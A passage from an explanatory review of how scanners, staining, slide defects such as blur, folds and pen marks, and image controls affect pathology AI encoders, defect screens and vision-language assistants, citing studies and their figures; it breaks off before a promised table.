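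Thiringer and colleagues compared the probabilities from different scanners with each other, not with patients' true results. Their curves therefore show that the probabilities differ between scanners, but not which scanner's probabilities are better calibrated.

They also measured how often the five scanners led to the same predicted class, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER. The HER2 results are hard to interpret because only 8.8% of patients were positive. ResNet50 had fairly high agreement on HER2 despite a low AUC, probably because it mostly predicted the more common class.

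The study covers one cancer type from one hospital. The researchers also didn't align individual tiles between scanners, so averages over whole slides may hide larger local changes.

### Mitosis detection in 2021

Earlier networks could do much worse on a new scanner. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast cancer, each on images from a single scanner. Aubreville measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of dividing cells that a network finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

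The average F1 score was 0.683 on new images from the training scanner. On images from another scanner, it was 0.325 according to the paper's abstract but 0.359 according to its text. The individual results average 0.36, which supports the figure in the text. They vary widely between scanner pairs. Networks trained on a Hamamatsu XR scored 0.138 on images from an Aperio CS2, while networks trained on the CS2 scored 0.390 on images from the XR.

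Each scanner had digitized slides from a different set of 50 patients, so the test was unpaired. All the patients came from one Dutch medical center, which limits differences in staining but doesn't remove differences between tumors. The scanner probably caused much of the loss, but exactly how much can't be determined from this study.

Aubreville also trained a classifier to recognize the scanner from each network's internal features. It was right more than 91% of the time on average, but its accuracy on a network's features was almost uncorrelated with that network's detection performance (0.039). As with hospital signatures in encoders, an easily recognized scanner signature doesn't necessarily cause errors.

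Training on images from a scanner doesn't guarantee good results on that scanner either. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), every network trained to outline tumors did worst on images from a CS2, although all of them had been trained on images from that scanner. Aubreville's best result, 0.751, came from networks trained and tested on a CS2, so the scanner's images aren't difficult for every task.

### MSIntuit and its thresholds

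MSIntuit is a commercial tool from Owkin that looks for signs of microsatellite instability (MSI) in slides of colorectal cancer. It either rules out MSI or recommends a standard laboratory test. For *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection*, Saillard, Dubois and colleagues (2023) collected slides from 600 consecutive patients and scanned them on a Philips and a Roche Ventana machine. MSIntuit had been trained on slides scanned on a third type of machine, a Leica Aperio. Owkin led this evaluation of its own product.

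For the 536 slides that passed quality checks on both scanners, the AUC was 0.88 on each, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98. The average difference between the scores was only 0.01, so there was little uniform shift like the one in the table above. The correlation alone couldn't rule out such a shift, because adding 0.10 to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Saillard and colleagues set a separate MSIntuit threshold for each scanner, using 30 slides from patients known to have MSI. The thresholds were almost identical, at 0.20045 for the Philips and 0.20202 for the Ventana. At these thresholds, MSIntuit flagged 96% and 98% of MSI cases for further testing and ruled out nearly half of the patients without MSI.

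The two scanners didn't always lead to the same decision. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of results, was 0.82. Combined with the published counts, this implies that roughly 9% of slides changed category. MSIntuit's threshold falls in the middle of the scores of patients without MSI, so even a small difference in score can move a slide across it.

Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with the scanner model. When the researchers scanned 30 slides eight times each on the Philips, Fleiss' kappa was also 0.82. The two values come from different samples and slightly different measures, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that rescanning a slide on the same machine can change about as many decisions as switching machines. During quality checks, the researchers also rescanned slides with large blurry areas and discarded those with too little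 tumor, so the comparison leaves out some of the most difficult images.

### What later encoders changed

Pretraining on pathology images without diagnostic labels seems to have made MSIntuit's predictions much more consistent across scanners. Its encoder learned from four million colorectal cancer images. When Saillard and colleagues replaced it with one trained on ordinary photographs and kept the other steps the same, the correlation between scanners fell from 0.98 to 0.82. It fell to 0.70 with an encoder trained on 100,000 labeled colorectal images. They suggest that MSIntuit's encoder did better because its training taught it to produce similar embeddings for heavily altered versions of the same image.

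Larger encoders still give results that depend on the scanner, as Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) found for pathology foundation models in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*. Filiot and colleagues agree that current encoders remain sensitive to scanners, but say that training on larger and more diverse collections has made them more robust.

Thiringer and colleagues found no such simple relationship. UNI2-h was not consistently more stable than UNI, and H-Optimus-1 did not clearly improve on H-Optimus-0. CTransPath, a much smaller encoder from 2022, was sometimes more stable than all four. Virchow2 beat Virchow by almost ten points at matching PLISM tiles across scanners, but on the Stockholm slides it was about as sensitive to the scanner as Virchow, or more so.

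CONCH and CONCHv1.5 gave the most stable embeddings overall and the most consistent predictions on four of the five tasks, though neither had the highest AUC. As in the hospital comparisons, this could be because they were trained on text or on more varied images. H0-mini, which was trained to copy H-Optimus-0, had more stable embeddings than the original, but the probabilities from classifiers built on it still shifted between scanners.

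None of these slide classifiers failed as badly on a new scanner as Aubreville's mitosis detectors. Better encoders may be part of the reason, but the tasks also differ. A mitosis detector depends on fine detail in single nuclei, while a slide classifier combines evidence from many tiles and can tolerate errors in some of them. Aubreville's networks were also trained on slides from only one scanner. Testing current encoders on mitosis detection, with the same slides scanned on several machines, would show how much of the improvement comes from the encoders.

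## What do blur, folds, bubbles and pen marks do to predictions?

Blur, folds, bubbles and pen marks usually affect only part of a slide, unlike a change of stain or scanner, but they can destroy the evidence in that part. The research below mostly covers encoders, image-text matching models and tools that screen slides for defects, but *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) also tested pathology assistants on blurred images.

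### What each defect does to the tissue

Blur mixes the light from each point of tissue with the light from neighboring points. As blur increases, the texture inside nuclei disappears first, then their outlines, while glands stay recognizable much longer.

A fold stacks two or more layers of the section. Their optical densities add, so the fold is darker than the tissue around it, and nuclei from different layers overlap in the image. Dark, crowded nuclei are a sign of cancer, so folded normal tissue can resemble a tumor.

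An air bubble bends light differently from the mounting medium around it. Its edge often appears as a dark ring, and the tissue beneath it can look faint, distorted or out of focus.

Pen marks hide tissue under ink. They can also give away the answer, because pathologists often draw them around a tumor.

### Artificial blur and real defocus

Researchers rarely have sharp and blurred scans of the same slide, so most experiments blur sharp tiles in software. The usual choice is Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve, and its width, *σ*, sets the strength. If a light-and-dark pattern repeats every *p* pixels, the share of its contrast that survives is

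*e*<sup>−2π²*σ*²/*p*²</sup>

On a tile where each pixel covers 0.5 µm, a blur of *σ* = 2 pixels removes more than 99% of the contrast from a pattern that repeats every 2 µm, like the texture inside a nucleus. A pattern that repeats every 10 µm, about the width of a nucleus, keeps 82% of its contrast, and one that repeats every 50 µm, on the scale of a gland, keeps 99%.

In the simplest optical model, an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into an even disk, not the bell curve of Gaussian blur. Some fine patterns then vanish, while slightly finer ones survive with light and dark swapped, which never happens with Gaussian blur. Real defocus also varies across a tile if the tissue is uneven, and it can differ between colors because a lens doesn't focus them all at exactly the same depth.

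Real defocus also happens before the camera adds noise and the software compresses the file, so a real out-of-focus image contains blurred tissue under sharp noise. Software blur is applied afterwards and smooths both the tissue and the noise. A model could tolerate one kind of blur better than the other, so results for artificial blur may not hold for real scans. Scanning the same slide in focus and at several fixed distances out of focus would test the effect of real blur directly.

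### A worst-case test of twelve encoders

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (July 2026), Yajnik, Asif and Minhas tested twelve pathology encoders and two ResNets with eleven kinds of image alteration. They trained a single linear layer on each encoder's embeddings for four tasks, all of which involve deciding whether a tile shows tumor, and then altered the test tiles.

REET, the software used to alter the images, sets a limit on how far an image may change and searches within it for the setting that causes the most error. With rotation, for instance, it tries different angles up to the limit and keeps the worst one. With pixel noise, it can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the error, so it builds noise aimed at one particular model.

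The researchers raise the limit in equal steps, from the weakest level to the strongest, and measure the AUC at each of the *L* steps. The average is the Perturbation Performance Index (PPI):

*PPI* = (*AUC*<sub>1</sub> + *AUC*<sub>2</sub> + … + *AUC*<sub>*L*</sub>) / *L*

If the AUC is 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 at five levels, the PPI is 0.92. Yajnik and colleagues describe a PPI of 1 as perfect robustness, but the index also depends on how well the classifier performed to begin with. A classifier whose AUC stays at 0.85 at all five levels is perfectly stable, but its PPI is only 0.85.

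Noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression harmed predictions the most, with PPIs of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Stain and color changes gave PPIs of 0.6 to 0.75. Blur, rotation, cropping and zooming did the least harm, with PPIs of 0.8 to 1.0.

A PPI of 0.4 is worse than guessing. It means that at some levels the classifier tended to rank tumor-free tiles above tumor tiles, which can happen because the search looks for noise that causes errors. Scanner noise isn't tailored to a particular encoder, so it should do much less harm than noise of the same strength in this test.

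The ranking of alterations also depends on how strong the researchers made the most severe level of each. A high PPI for blur could mean that encoders tolerate blur or that the strongest blur was mild. The tasks also make tolerance more likely, since a model can often recognize a tumor from the arrangement of the tissue. These results are weak evidence about tasks such as counting dividing cells. The nine alterations that the paper names don't include folds, bubbles or pen marks.

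Larger encoders were only slightly more robust. The correlation between parameter count and average PPI ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across the four datasets. Robustness improved from small to mid-sized encoders and leveled off somewhere between 300 and 600 million parameters. EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon-v2 did best, although EXAONEPath is one of the smaller encoders. The three encoders with more than a billion parameters, Prov-GigaPath, H-Optimus-0 and H-Optimus-1, did no better than the mid-sized ones and sometimes did worse.

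In a second experiment, the researchers grouped similar tiles by their embeddings and kept each group entirely in the training data or the test data, so that the test tiles looked unlike anything the classifier had trained on. The average AUC fell by 0.02 on the easiest dataset and 0.23 on the hardest. The correlation between model size and AUC was 0.22 and not statistically significant, and AUC again did not improve beyond about 600 million parameters.

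The leveling-off doesn't show that enlarging any one encoder would be useless, because there were only twelve encoders and they also differ in their data and training methods. Yajnik and colleagues suggest that future models should combine images with other kinds of data, such as text, but their study can't directly support that advice because none of the twelve encoders learned from text.

Phikon-v2 was among the best here despite its low PathoROB index, so a model that is robust to altered tiles isn't always robust to hospital signatures.

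### Matching damaged images with text

In an image-text matching model, a defect can move an image's embedding closer to the wrong description. *Benchmarking PathCLIP for Pathology Image Analysis* (Zheng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test. PathCLIP classified 1,144 bone tumor images as living tumor, dead tumor or no tumor, and 8,406 lung images as tumor or normal tissue. The researchers altered the images in seven ways, including Gaussian blur and drawn pen marks, at four levels each.

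PathCLIP was right for 69.7% of the unaltered bone images and 92.1% of the unaltered lung images. The table shows its accuracy on altered images. Brightness, contrast, saturation and hue can each change in two directions, and the table gives the worse result of the two.

| Alteration | Bone, mild | Bone, strong | Lung, mild | Lung, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 63.5% | 59.5% | 52.4% | 21.8% |
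| Lower resolution | 63.5% | 60.0% | 71.5% | 22.4% |
| Hue | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.7% | 38.5% |
| Drawn pen marks | 57.3% | 56.3% | 50.3% | 43.5% |
| Contrast | 63.1% | 58.2% | 72.0% | 63.7% |
| Brightness | 63.2% | 59.4% | 76.3% | 65.3% |
| Saturation | 62.8% | 59.3% | 72.0% | 71.0% |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that PathCLIP is relatively robust, but that blur and low resolution can severely reduce its accuracy. The lung results fit the second claim. Under the strongest blur, PathCLIP classified 21.8% of lung images correctly, which is exactly the share that show normal tissue. The published F1 score also matches what a model would get by calling every image normal, so PathCLIP almost certainly missed nearly all the tumors.

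On the bone images, blur did less harm than pen marks at every level. Image size may explain the difference between the datasets. The bone images measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, but PathCLIP receives them at 224 by 224. Cutting their resolution by 60% still leaves about 410 pixels on a side, more than PathCLIP can use, and accuracy stayed near 63%. Accuracy fell to 60% only with an 80% cut, which leaves 205 pixels. If the researchers blurred the images before shrinking them for PathCLIP, a blur 4 pixels wide would shrink to less than one pixel. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (Al Majzoub, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lung collection includes images as small as 150 pixels on a side, so the same settings could destroy much more detail there.

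Changing the saturation of the lung images by 20% cut accuracy from 92.1% to 72 or 73%, but a 60% change lowered it only slightly further, to 71 or 72%. Most other mild alterations lowered accuracy about as much as the 20% change. The alterations themselves can hardly explain this, so a shared step in preparing the altered images may have caused part of the loss. Comparing mild with strong alterations avoids that problem, and on the lung images, the losses from lower resolution, hue changes and blur still stand out.

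Under blur, PathCLIP's embeddings kept more information about tissue class than the accuracy of its answers indicated. Zheng and colleagues also measured how often all five of an image's nearest neighbors shared its class. On the lung images, this fell from 94.8% to 74.4% under the strongest blur, compared with about 23% for random neighbors. Neighbors from the same slide may have raised these figures, but tumor and normal tissue evidently remained partly separate. Blur probably moved most of the image embeddings toward the description of normal tissue. A classifier trained on embeddings of blurred images might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy. This could be one reason why blur affected Yajnik's encoders less, since they were used with trained classifiers.

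PathCLIP is now an old model. Al Majzoub and colleagues tested CONCH and six other image-text models, but not MUSK, and they didn't add blur or slide defects. Instead, they shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. The weakest setting had little effect, while the strongest lowered accuracy by up to 20%. PLIP and two other models trained on material from the internet were more robust than CONCH, which performed best overall on unaltered images. Like REET's noise, this pattern wouldn't arise by accident in a laboratory, so the result doesn't show how blur or folds would affect CONCH's predictions.

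### Pen marks on real slides

Dust and bubbles land in random places, but most pen marks lie close to diagnostically important tissue, as *Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024) notes. A classifier trained on marked slides can learn to treat ink as a sign of tumor. It would do well on other slides from the same archive, but the ink would be missing at a laboratory that scans unmarked slides, like the one in Coimbra.

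In the training data for *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma*, a study of nerve tumors, pen marks remained on slides of the hybrid tumors because the researchers hadn't cropped tightly enough around the tissue. The schwannoma samples were smaller, so their tiles included more background and more staircase-like edges. A model could have used either feature to tell the tumors apart. The test slides had different defects, mainly blur and local scanning errors, and the researchers consider this mismatch a key reason for the drop in performance. Retraining the models with the ink and edges masked out would show how much those features contributed.

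Pen marks are less dangerous if they appear on every slide, because a model then can't use their presence to predict the diagnosis. In *Weakly supervised detection and classification of basal cell carcinoma using graph-transformer*, all the slides carried handwritten numbers, some as large as the tissue. The software that cut the slides into tiles also treated the writing as background and excluded it from the training data.

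The evidence on how folds and bubbles affect predictions is weaker. In *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (2021), Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues digitally reproduced the major types of artifact on slides from four institutions and ran an existing prostate cancer detector on them. Any artifact could substantially reduce the detector's performance if it was severe enough. However, the artifacts were simulated, and the detector predates today's pathology encoders. In *Deep Learning-Assisted Quality Control of Histology Teaching Slides* (2026), Koparir, Gencer and Sengur used real folds, in 1,228 images of animal or human teaching material, but they trained networks to find the folds and didn't measure their effect on a diagnosis.

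A fairer test would compare a model's answers on neighboring sections of the same tissue, one flat and one folded.

### Finding defects before diagnosis

Laboratories can also screen slides and exclude damaged tiles from the model's input. *HistoART* (Kahaki, Webber and colleagues, 2025) describes three such screens built at the US Food and Drug Administration. One is a version of UNI trained further on tiles with and without defects, and another is a ResNet50 trained in the same way. The third uses handcrafted measurements of texture, color and repeating patterns. Each screen scores a tile and flags it if the score passes a cutoff.

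The researchers tested the screens on 10,258 tiles from ten slides held out of training. The table shows the share of each defect that the screens detected when distinguishing it from clean tissue.

| Defect | Test tiles | UNI | ResNet50 | Handcrafted measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 5,996 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Blur | 1,137 | 98.6% | 95.0% | 99.6% |
| Tissue damage | 1,013 | 86.9% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
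| Air bubbles | 846 | 93.3% | 69.3% | 51.7% |
| Pen marks | 170 | 98.5% | 30.2% | 99.0% |
| Folds | 131 | 95.6% | 51.8% | 100% |

The UNI version did best overall, with an AUC of 0.995 and an accuracy of 97.6% at separating defective from clean tiles. But only 965 of the test tiles were clean, so flagging every tile would have been 90.6% accurate. The published figures imply that the UNI version wrongly flagged about 8 to 10% of the clean tiles, and the ResNet50 about 40%.

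Such errors matter more on routine slides, where most tissue is clean. In Coimbra, artifacts covered about 1.5% of the tissue on the median slide. If a slide yields 10,000 tiles and 150 are defective, a screen that finds 98% of the defects and wrongly flags 9% of the clean tiles would remove 147 defective tiles and 887 clean ones. About six of every seven discarded tiles would be usable. The share of clean tiles wrongly flagged could be lower on routine slides, because the clean tiles in the test came from only ten slides, but the accuracy of 97.6% doesn't rule out losing this many.

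Other tools outline the defect instead of flagging the whole tile. Patil, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Segmentation Based Quality Control of Histopathology Whole Slide Images*, trained separate networks to outline tissue, blur, folds and pen marks. They ran the networks on 11,666 TCGA slides and compared the areas the networks kept with those kept by HistoQC, a widely used older tool. The two agreed closely on 60% of slides. On 20 slides where they agreed least, pathologists preferred the new networks' outlines on 16, without knowing which tool had produced which. HistoQC often kept folds as usable tissue, while the new networks sometimes missed small bubbles or removed debris that they should have kept.

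Patil and colleagues trained their network on artificial blur, made by averaging the pixels in a square. They also trained their tissue network to recognize fat as a separate class, because fat looks smooth and can be mistaken for blur. Fat causes problems for other screens too.

### What the software counts as tissue

Before screening a slide for artifacts, software has to separate the tissue from the bare glass. *The Effect of Tissue Detection on False Positives of Diffusion-Based Artifact Detection* (Moutselos and Maglogiannis, September 2026) showed that this step, which researchers usually treat as neutral, can cause most of a screen's false alarms.

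The researchers train their screen only on clean tissue. It learns to remove noise they add to an image, and later flags any region where it does this poorly. It doesn't need labeled examples of folds or bubbles, but it tends to flag any kind of normal tissue that was missing from its training images.

Software commonly finds tissue by measuring color saturation. It picks the cutoff that best divides the slide's pixels into two groups and keeps the more colorful group. Fat and lung tissue consist largely of clear spaces between thin walls, so the software often misclassifies them as glass, which leaves them out of the screen's training data. Detecting tissue by texture instead cut the share of clean tissue that the screen wrongly flagged from 10.2% to 1.6%. With tissue outlines from GrandQC, the share was 0.9%.

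The texture method also produced more training images, but that didn't explain the improvement. With a random subset about the size of the original training set, the screen wrongly flagged 1.3%. Removing images with pen marks from the original training set made no difference.

These results rest on only four clean test slides, and the largest improvement came from a fatty breast slide, where false alarms fell from 47.0% to 6.8%. On 55 clean images from another collection, false alarms fell from 22.6% to 17.7%, which didn't meet the researchers' preset standard for confirming the effect. With a different kind of screen, based on UNI2-h embeddings, false alarms fell only from 10.6% to 9.0%. The change in tissue detection didn't make the original screen miss more defects, but that screen was already poor at finding some of them. Even after the change, it flagged only 15% of the folded area and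 10% of the area under bubbles, compared with 67% of the out-of-focus area.

Pen marks caused a more serious problem. On three slides with thick ink, the saturation method kept the ink as tissue and dropped much of the ordinary tissue, including dense carcinoma. Moutselos and Maglogiannis note that the method is close to the default in CLAM, software that many researchers use to prepare slides for classification. Slide preparation could therefore remove part of a tumor before the slide is screened for defects or classified.

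### How much to discard

*Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (2020) argues that rejecting a whole slide because of some ink may not be feasible, since the rest of the slide contains valuable information. The same applies to a tile only partly covered by ink. Suppose a classifier reports cancer if at least five tiles look like tumor, and a laboratory wants to use it on two slides with pen marks.

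Slide A has no cancer. Ink touches 100 of its tiles and covers more than half the area of 60 of them. The classifier misclassifies 12 of those 60 as tumor, along with 2 of the other 40. Slide B has a small metastasis that fills ten tiles. A pathologist has drawn around it, so ink touches six of the ten and covers more than half the area of two. The classifier misses the tumor in those two tiles and classifies every other tile on the slide correctly.

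| Rule | Slide A: tiles called tumor | Slide B: tiles called tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every tile | 14 (false alarm) | 8 (cancer found) |
| Discard tiles more than half covered | 2 (correctly negative) | 8 (cancer found) |
| Discard tiles with any ink | 0 (correctly negative) | 4 (**cancer missed**) |

The strictest rule removes the most ink but misses the cancer. It would seem harmless in a test on large tumors, which can lose many tiles and still be detected. The middle rule gets both slides right here, but both it and keeping every tile would fail on a metastasis of four tiles.

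The best screening rule depends on how much a defect harms the particular classifier. A laboratory can measure this by running the classifier with and without screening on slides with known diagnoses, and it needs to count small tumors separately. It can also limit how much tissue the screen may remove before a person has to look at the slide. HistoART already reports the number of usable tiles and the types of defect it found. If the screen has removed tissue next to a pen mark, a "no cancer" result covers only the remaining tissue.

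## Do pathology assistants change their answers when the image is altered?

When a pathology assistant gives the same diagnosis for a sharp image and a blurred copy, it may be robust to the blur, provided the glands are still recognizable. It may also have worked out the answer from the question without using the image. This ambiguity doesn't arise with encoders, because they receive no question.

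Many benchmark questions are easy to answer without looking at the image. For example, a multiple-choice question might ask which feature in the image supports a diagnosis of squamous cell carcinoma, with "keratin pearls" as one of the options. Anyone who has read a pathology textbook could pick that option without seeing the image. A model that does the same will give the same answer regardless of blur, tissue folds or changes in stain.

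### Controls that separate robustness from guessing

Researchers tell the two explanations apart by removing or replacing the image while keeping the question the same. *PathBind*, a benchmark from July 2026, uses several of the controls below. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a similar set for medical models in general.

| Control | What the model receives with the question | What the control tests |
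|---|---|---|
| No image | Nothing | How far the wording and general knowledge are enough |
| Blank image | A uniform image | Whether an image without content changes the answer |
| Wrong image | An image that belongs to another question | Whether the answer depends on this particular tissue |
| Hard negative | A similar image with a different correct answer | Whether the model detects the decisive difference |
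| Shuffled image | Small squares of the right image in random order | Whether the model needs the arrangement of the tissue or only its texture |
| Increasing blur | The right image with less and less fine detail | How much detail the answer depends on |

A model that uses the image well should keep its answer when an alteration leaves the evidence visible, and become less accurate when an alteration removes it. If it gives the same answer in both cases, the image made no difference to that answer. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the question's wording and the tissue may support the same option.

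Most studies report accuracy under each control, which can hide how many answers changed. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also counted how often the answer stayed the same. They tested seven models on yes/no questions from three medical benchmarks, none specific to pathology. Removing the image lowered average accuracy by 21.8 points, from 76.2% to 54.4%, but changed 39.6% of the answers.

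With only two possible answers, every change turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so the two figures imply that about 30.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.9% from wrong to right. The other 60.4% stayed the same, compared with about half for two unrelated sets of answers with the same shares of "yes". An unrelated medical image left 61.9% of answers unchanged. These models clearly used the images, though some of their answers may not have depended on them.

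### How much can a model answer without the image?

*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, which introduces PathBind, first tested 18 models on five existing pathology benchmarks. Gemini-3-Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, averaged 76.0% with images and 53.5% without them. Random guessing would average 32.2%, so Gemini-3-Pro kept almost half of its advantage over guessing when it had only the text. GPT-5.4 averaged 68.1% with images and 46.9% without.

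The text helped mainly on multiple-choice questions. Without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored 48.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.5% on the yes/no questions in the Quilt-VQA benchmark, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The answer options probably supply many of the clues, since a model can rule out options that don't fit the question.

Text-only accuracy measures what a model can do without the image, but the model may still use the image when it has one. The prompt in this experiment also encouraged guessing, because it instructed the models to describe the cells and tissue "in the image" even when there was no image, and to answer with a single option. An assistant in a clinic should be able to reply that the image is missing.

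*PathoJev* (2026) shows that models with similar accuracy can differ in how much they depend on the images. Its two pathology models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, scored almost the same on the PathVQA benchmark when given the images (94.6% and 95.1%). Without images, the smaller model fell to 62.1%, but the larger one still scored 86.2%. The larger model had apparently learned much more about which answers go with which questions. On PathMMU's small test set, the smaller model scored 71.9% with images and 54.5% without.

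The same study includes a test that a model can't solve from the text alone, because it pairs slides so that the same statement is true of one and false of the other. The text-only control had an AUC of 0.511, close to guessing, while the two PathoJev models scored 0.728 and 0.729. The larger model's advantage on text therefore didn't help it here. Both slides in a pair come from the same TCGA project, which generally covers one cancer type, but they could come from different hospitals, so the test doesn't necessarily rule out a shortcut through a hospital signature.

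### Blank images and wrong images

The PathBind researchers also replaced the images in PathMMU's small test set with blank or wrong ones. The wrong images came from either the same part of the benchmark as the question or a different part. Random guessing would score 23.4%.

| Model | Right image | No image | Blank image | Wrong image, same part | Wrong image, other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
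| Patho-R1 | 63.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 62.6% | 51.2% | 51.4% | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 57.5% | 45.7% | 41.5% | 42.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% | 34.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 48.6% | 35.1% | 9.0% | 34.2% | 36.6% |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 42.0% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.0% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 33.1% | 32.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.3% | 32.1% | 30.9% | 33.1% | 33.3% |

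Patho-R1, PathGen-LLaVA and Quilt-LLaVA are pathology assistants, HuatuoGPT-Vision is a broader medical model, and the other four are general-purpose models.

Patho-R1 and PathGen-LLaVA have almost the same accuracy with the right image, and both lose 11 to 15 points with a blank one. With the wrong image, Patho-R1 loses 18.5 to 19.5 points, but PathGen-LLaVA loses only 5.2 to 6.3. PathGen-LLaVA therefore does better with the wrong tissue than with none, even though the wrong image can't normally contain the evidence for the answer. Perhaps it works best when its input resembles its training data, which paired questions with images. A study that used only blank images would overstate how much PathGen-LLaVA depends on the right tissue.

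A drop in accuracy with blank images does not necessarily show that a model normally relies on the tissue. Qwen2-VL scored 35.1% with no image but only 9.0% with blank images, far below guessing, possibly because it often failed to choose an option when the image was blank.

These figures don't show how many answers changed. Patho-R1's accuracy fell from 63.1% with the right image to 47.8% with a blank one, so at least 15.3% of its answers must have changed. Up to 89.1% could have changed, because the smallest possible overlap between the two sets of correct answers is 63.1 + 47.8 − 100 = 10.9% of the questions. The paper gives an example in which Patho-R1 chose the same correct option with the right image, no image, a blank image and an unrelated image, but doesn't report how often this happened.

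### Does pathology training weaken the use of images?

Patho-R1 is the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL with further training on pathology. On PathMMU's small test set, this training raised accuracy by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them, so the benefit of the image shrank from 21.1 to 15.3 points. The PathBind paper uses the term "domain training illusion" for this pattern, in which training improves the answers more than it improves the use of visual evidence.

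Patho-R1 may benefit less from the images than Qwen2.5-VL because it can answer more questions from the text alone, which leaves fewer for the images to help with. The smaller benefit therefore doesn't show that it uses images less well. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL gets 69.5% of the questions wrong, and adding them reduces its errors by 21.1 points, or 30%. Patho-R1 gets 52.2% wrong without images, and adding them reduces its errors by 15.3 points, or 29%. Measured by the percentage reduction in errors, the further training hardly changed how much the images helped.

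For the other models, pathology training doesn't seem to have a uniform effect on how much a model benefits from the image. Averaged over the benchmarks, images eliminated 18.8% of the text-only errors for PathGen-LLaVA, compared with 13.5% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, the model it builds on. But they eliminated 10.6% for Quilt-LLaVA, compared with 13.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The researchers also examined attention, the weights that determine how strongly each word draws on each part of the image. They gave the models the name of a structure and compared the 20% of the image that received the most attention with an expert-approved box. On the larger of the two test sets, the overlap (the area shared by both regions divided by the total area they cover) was 23.3% for Qwen2.5-VL and 17.4% for Patho-R1.

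Those percentages are low partly because the boxes are small. The median box covers only 4.8% of the image, so even if the marked fifth contained the whole box, the overlap would be 4.8/20, or 24%. The marked area covered 71.6% of the box on average for Qwen2.5-VL and 55.9% for Patho-R1, compared with 20% for a randomly placed area. Both models direct attention to roughly the right place, but Patho-R1 does so less accurately. This is better evidence for the researchers' argument than the smaller benefit from images, though attention to a structure doesn't prove that the structure determined the answer.

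### Questions that need the image

To build PathBind, the researchers tried to remove questions that models could answer from the text alone. They started with 13,139 questions and removed those that both GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro answered correctly without images. They then removed questions that at least three of five other language models could answer, which left 6,356. Pathologists selected 1,500 of these, and the researchers added 600 questions based on images from a private teaching atlas.

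On the full set of 2,100 questions, the images raised Patho-R1's accuracy by 18.0 points, compared with 11.6 on the original benchmarks, and PathGen-LLaVA's by 16.9 points, compared with 9.8. Gemini-3-Pro gained 22.3 points, about the same as on the original benchmarks, and still averaged 54.2% without images.

The filter evidently left in some questions that both models could answer without images. Among the 1,500 selected questions, Gemini-3-Pro answered about 55.1% correctly without images and GPT-5.4 about 49.8%. If the filter had removed every question that both could answer, these shares could add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 104.9%. Some answers must therefore have changed since the filtering, unless the researchers changed the questions. Someone testing altered images could mistake such changes between runs for an effect of the alteration. Running the model twice on the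 unaltered image would show how many changes to expect.

### What stable accuracy under blur means

PathBind also blurred PathMMU's images by increasing amounts. It reports that several models stayed relatively stable under moderate or even strong blur, and interprets this as limited sensitivity to fine detail.

Patho-R1 loses only about 15 points of accuracy in the blank-image control, so even blur that destroyed all the visual evidence might lower its accuracy by no more than that. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the difference is under 5 points. A small loss under blur can therefore mean that the model made little use of the image in the first place. Dividing the loss under blur by the loss with a blank image would make the models easier to compare. If blur lowered Patho-R1's accuracy by 5 points, for example, the model would have lost about a third of the benefit it gets from images.

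A model can also depend on the image and still tolerate heavy damage to it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested models on general benchmarks outside pathology. Without images, all the models' accuracy fell to near chance, but severe degradation, such as mixing the image with random noise, barely changed it. Coarse shapes may have been enough to answer many of the questions.

The same is plausible in pathology, since glands stay recognizable when blur hides detail in the nuclei. Researchers could check this by scoring questions about glands separately from questions about dividing cells. From an average over both kinds, they couldn't tell whether an assistant relies on the glands or ignores the image.

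### Reports before and after a stain change

Multiple-choice questions limit how much an answer can change, but a written report can change in many ways. Chen, Meng and Su (2026), in *PathGLS*, measure how similar an assistant's reports stay when they alter its input. The assistant first writes a report on the original image. It then writes one on a recolored copy, made with Macenko's method, and another after the researchers add a false clinical history to the prompt. They calculate the stability score as

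*S* = 1 − ½ ( |*Δ*<sub>stain</sub>| + |*Δ*<sub>history</sub>| )

Each *Δ* measures how much one of the new reports differs in meaning from the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores of LLaVA-Med (a general medical assistant), Quilt-LLaVA, and MedGemma-4B (a medical model from Google).

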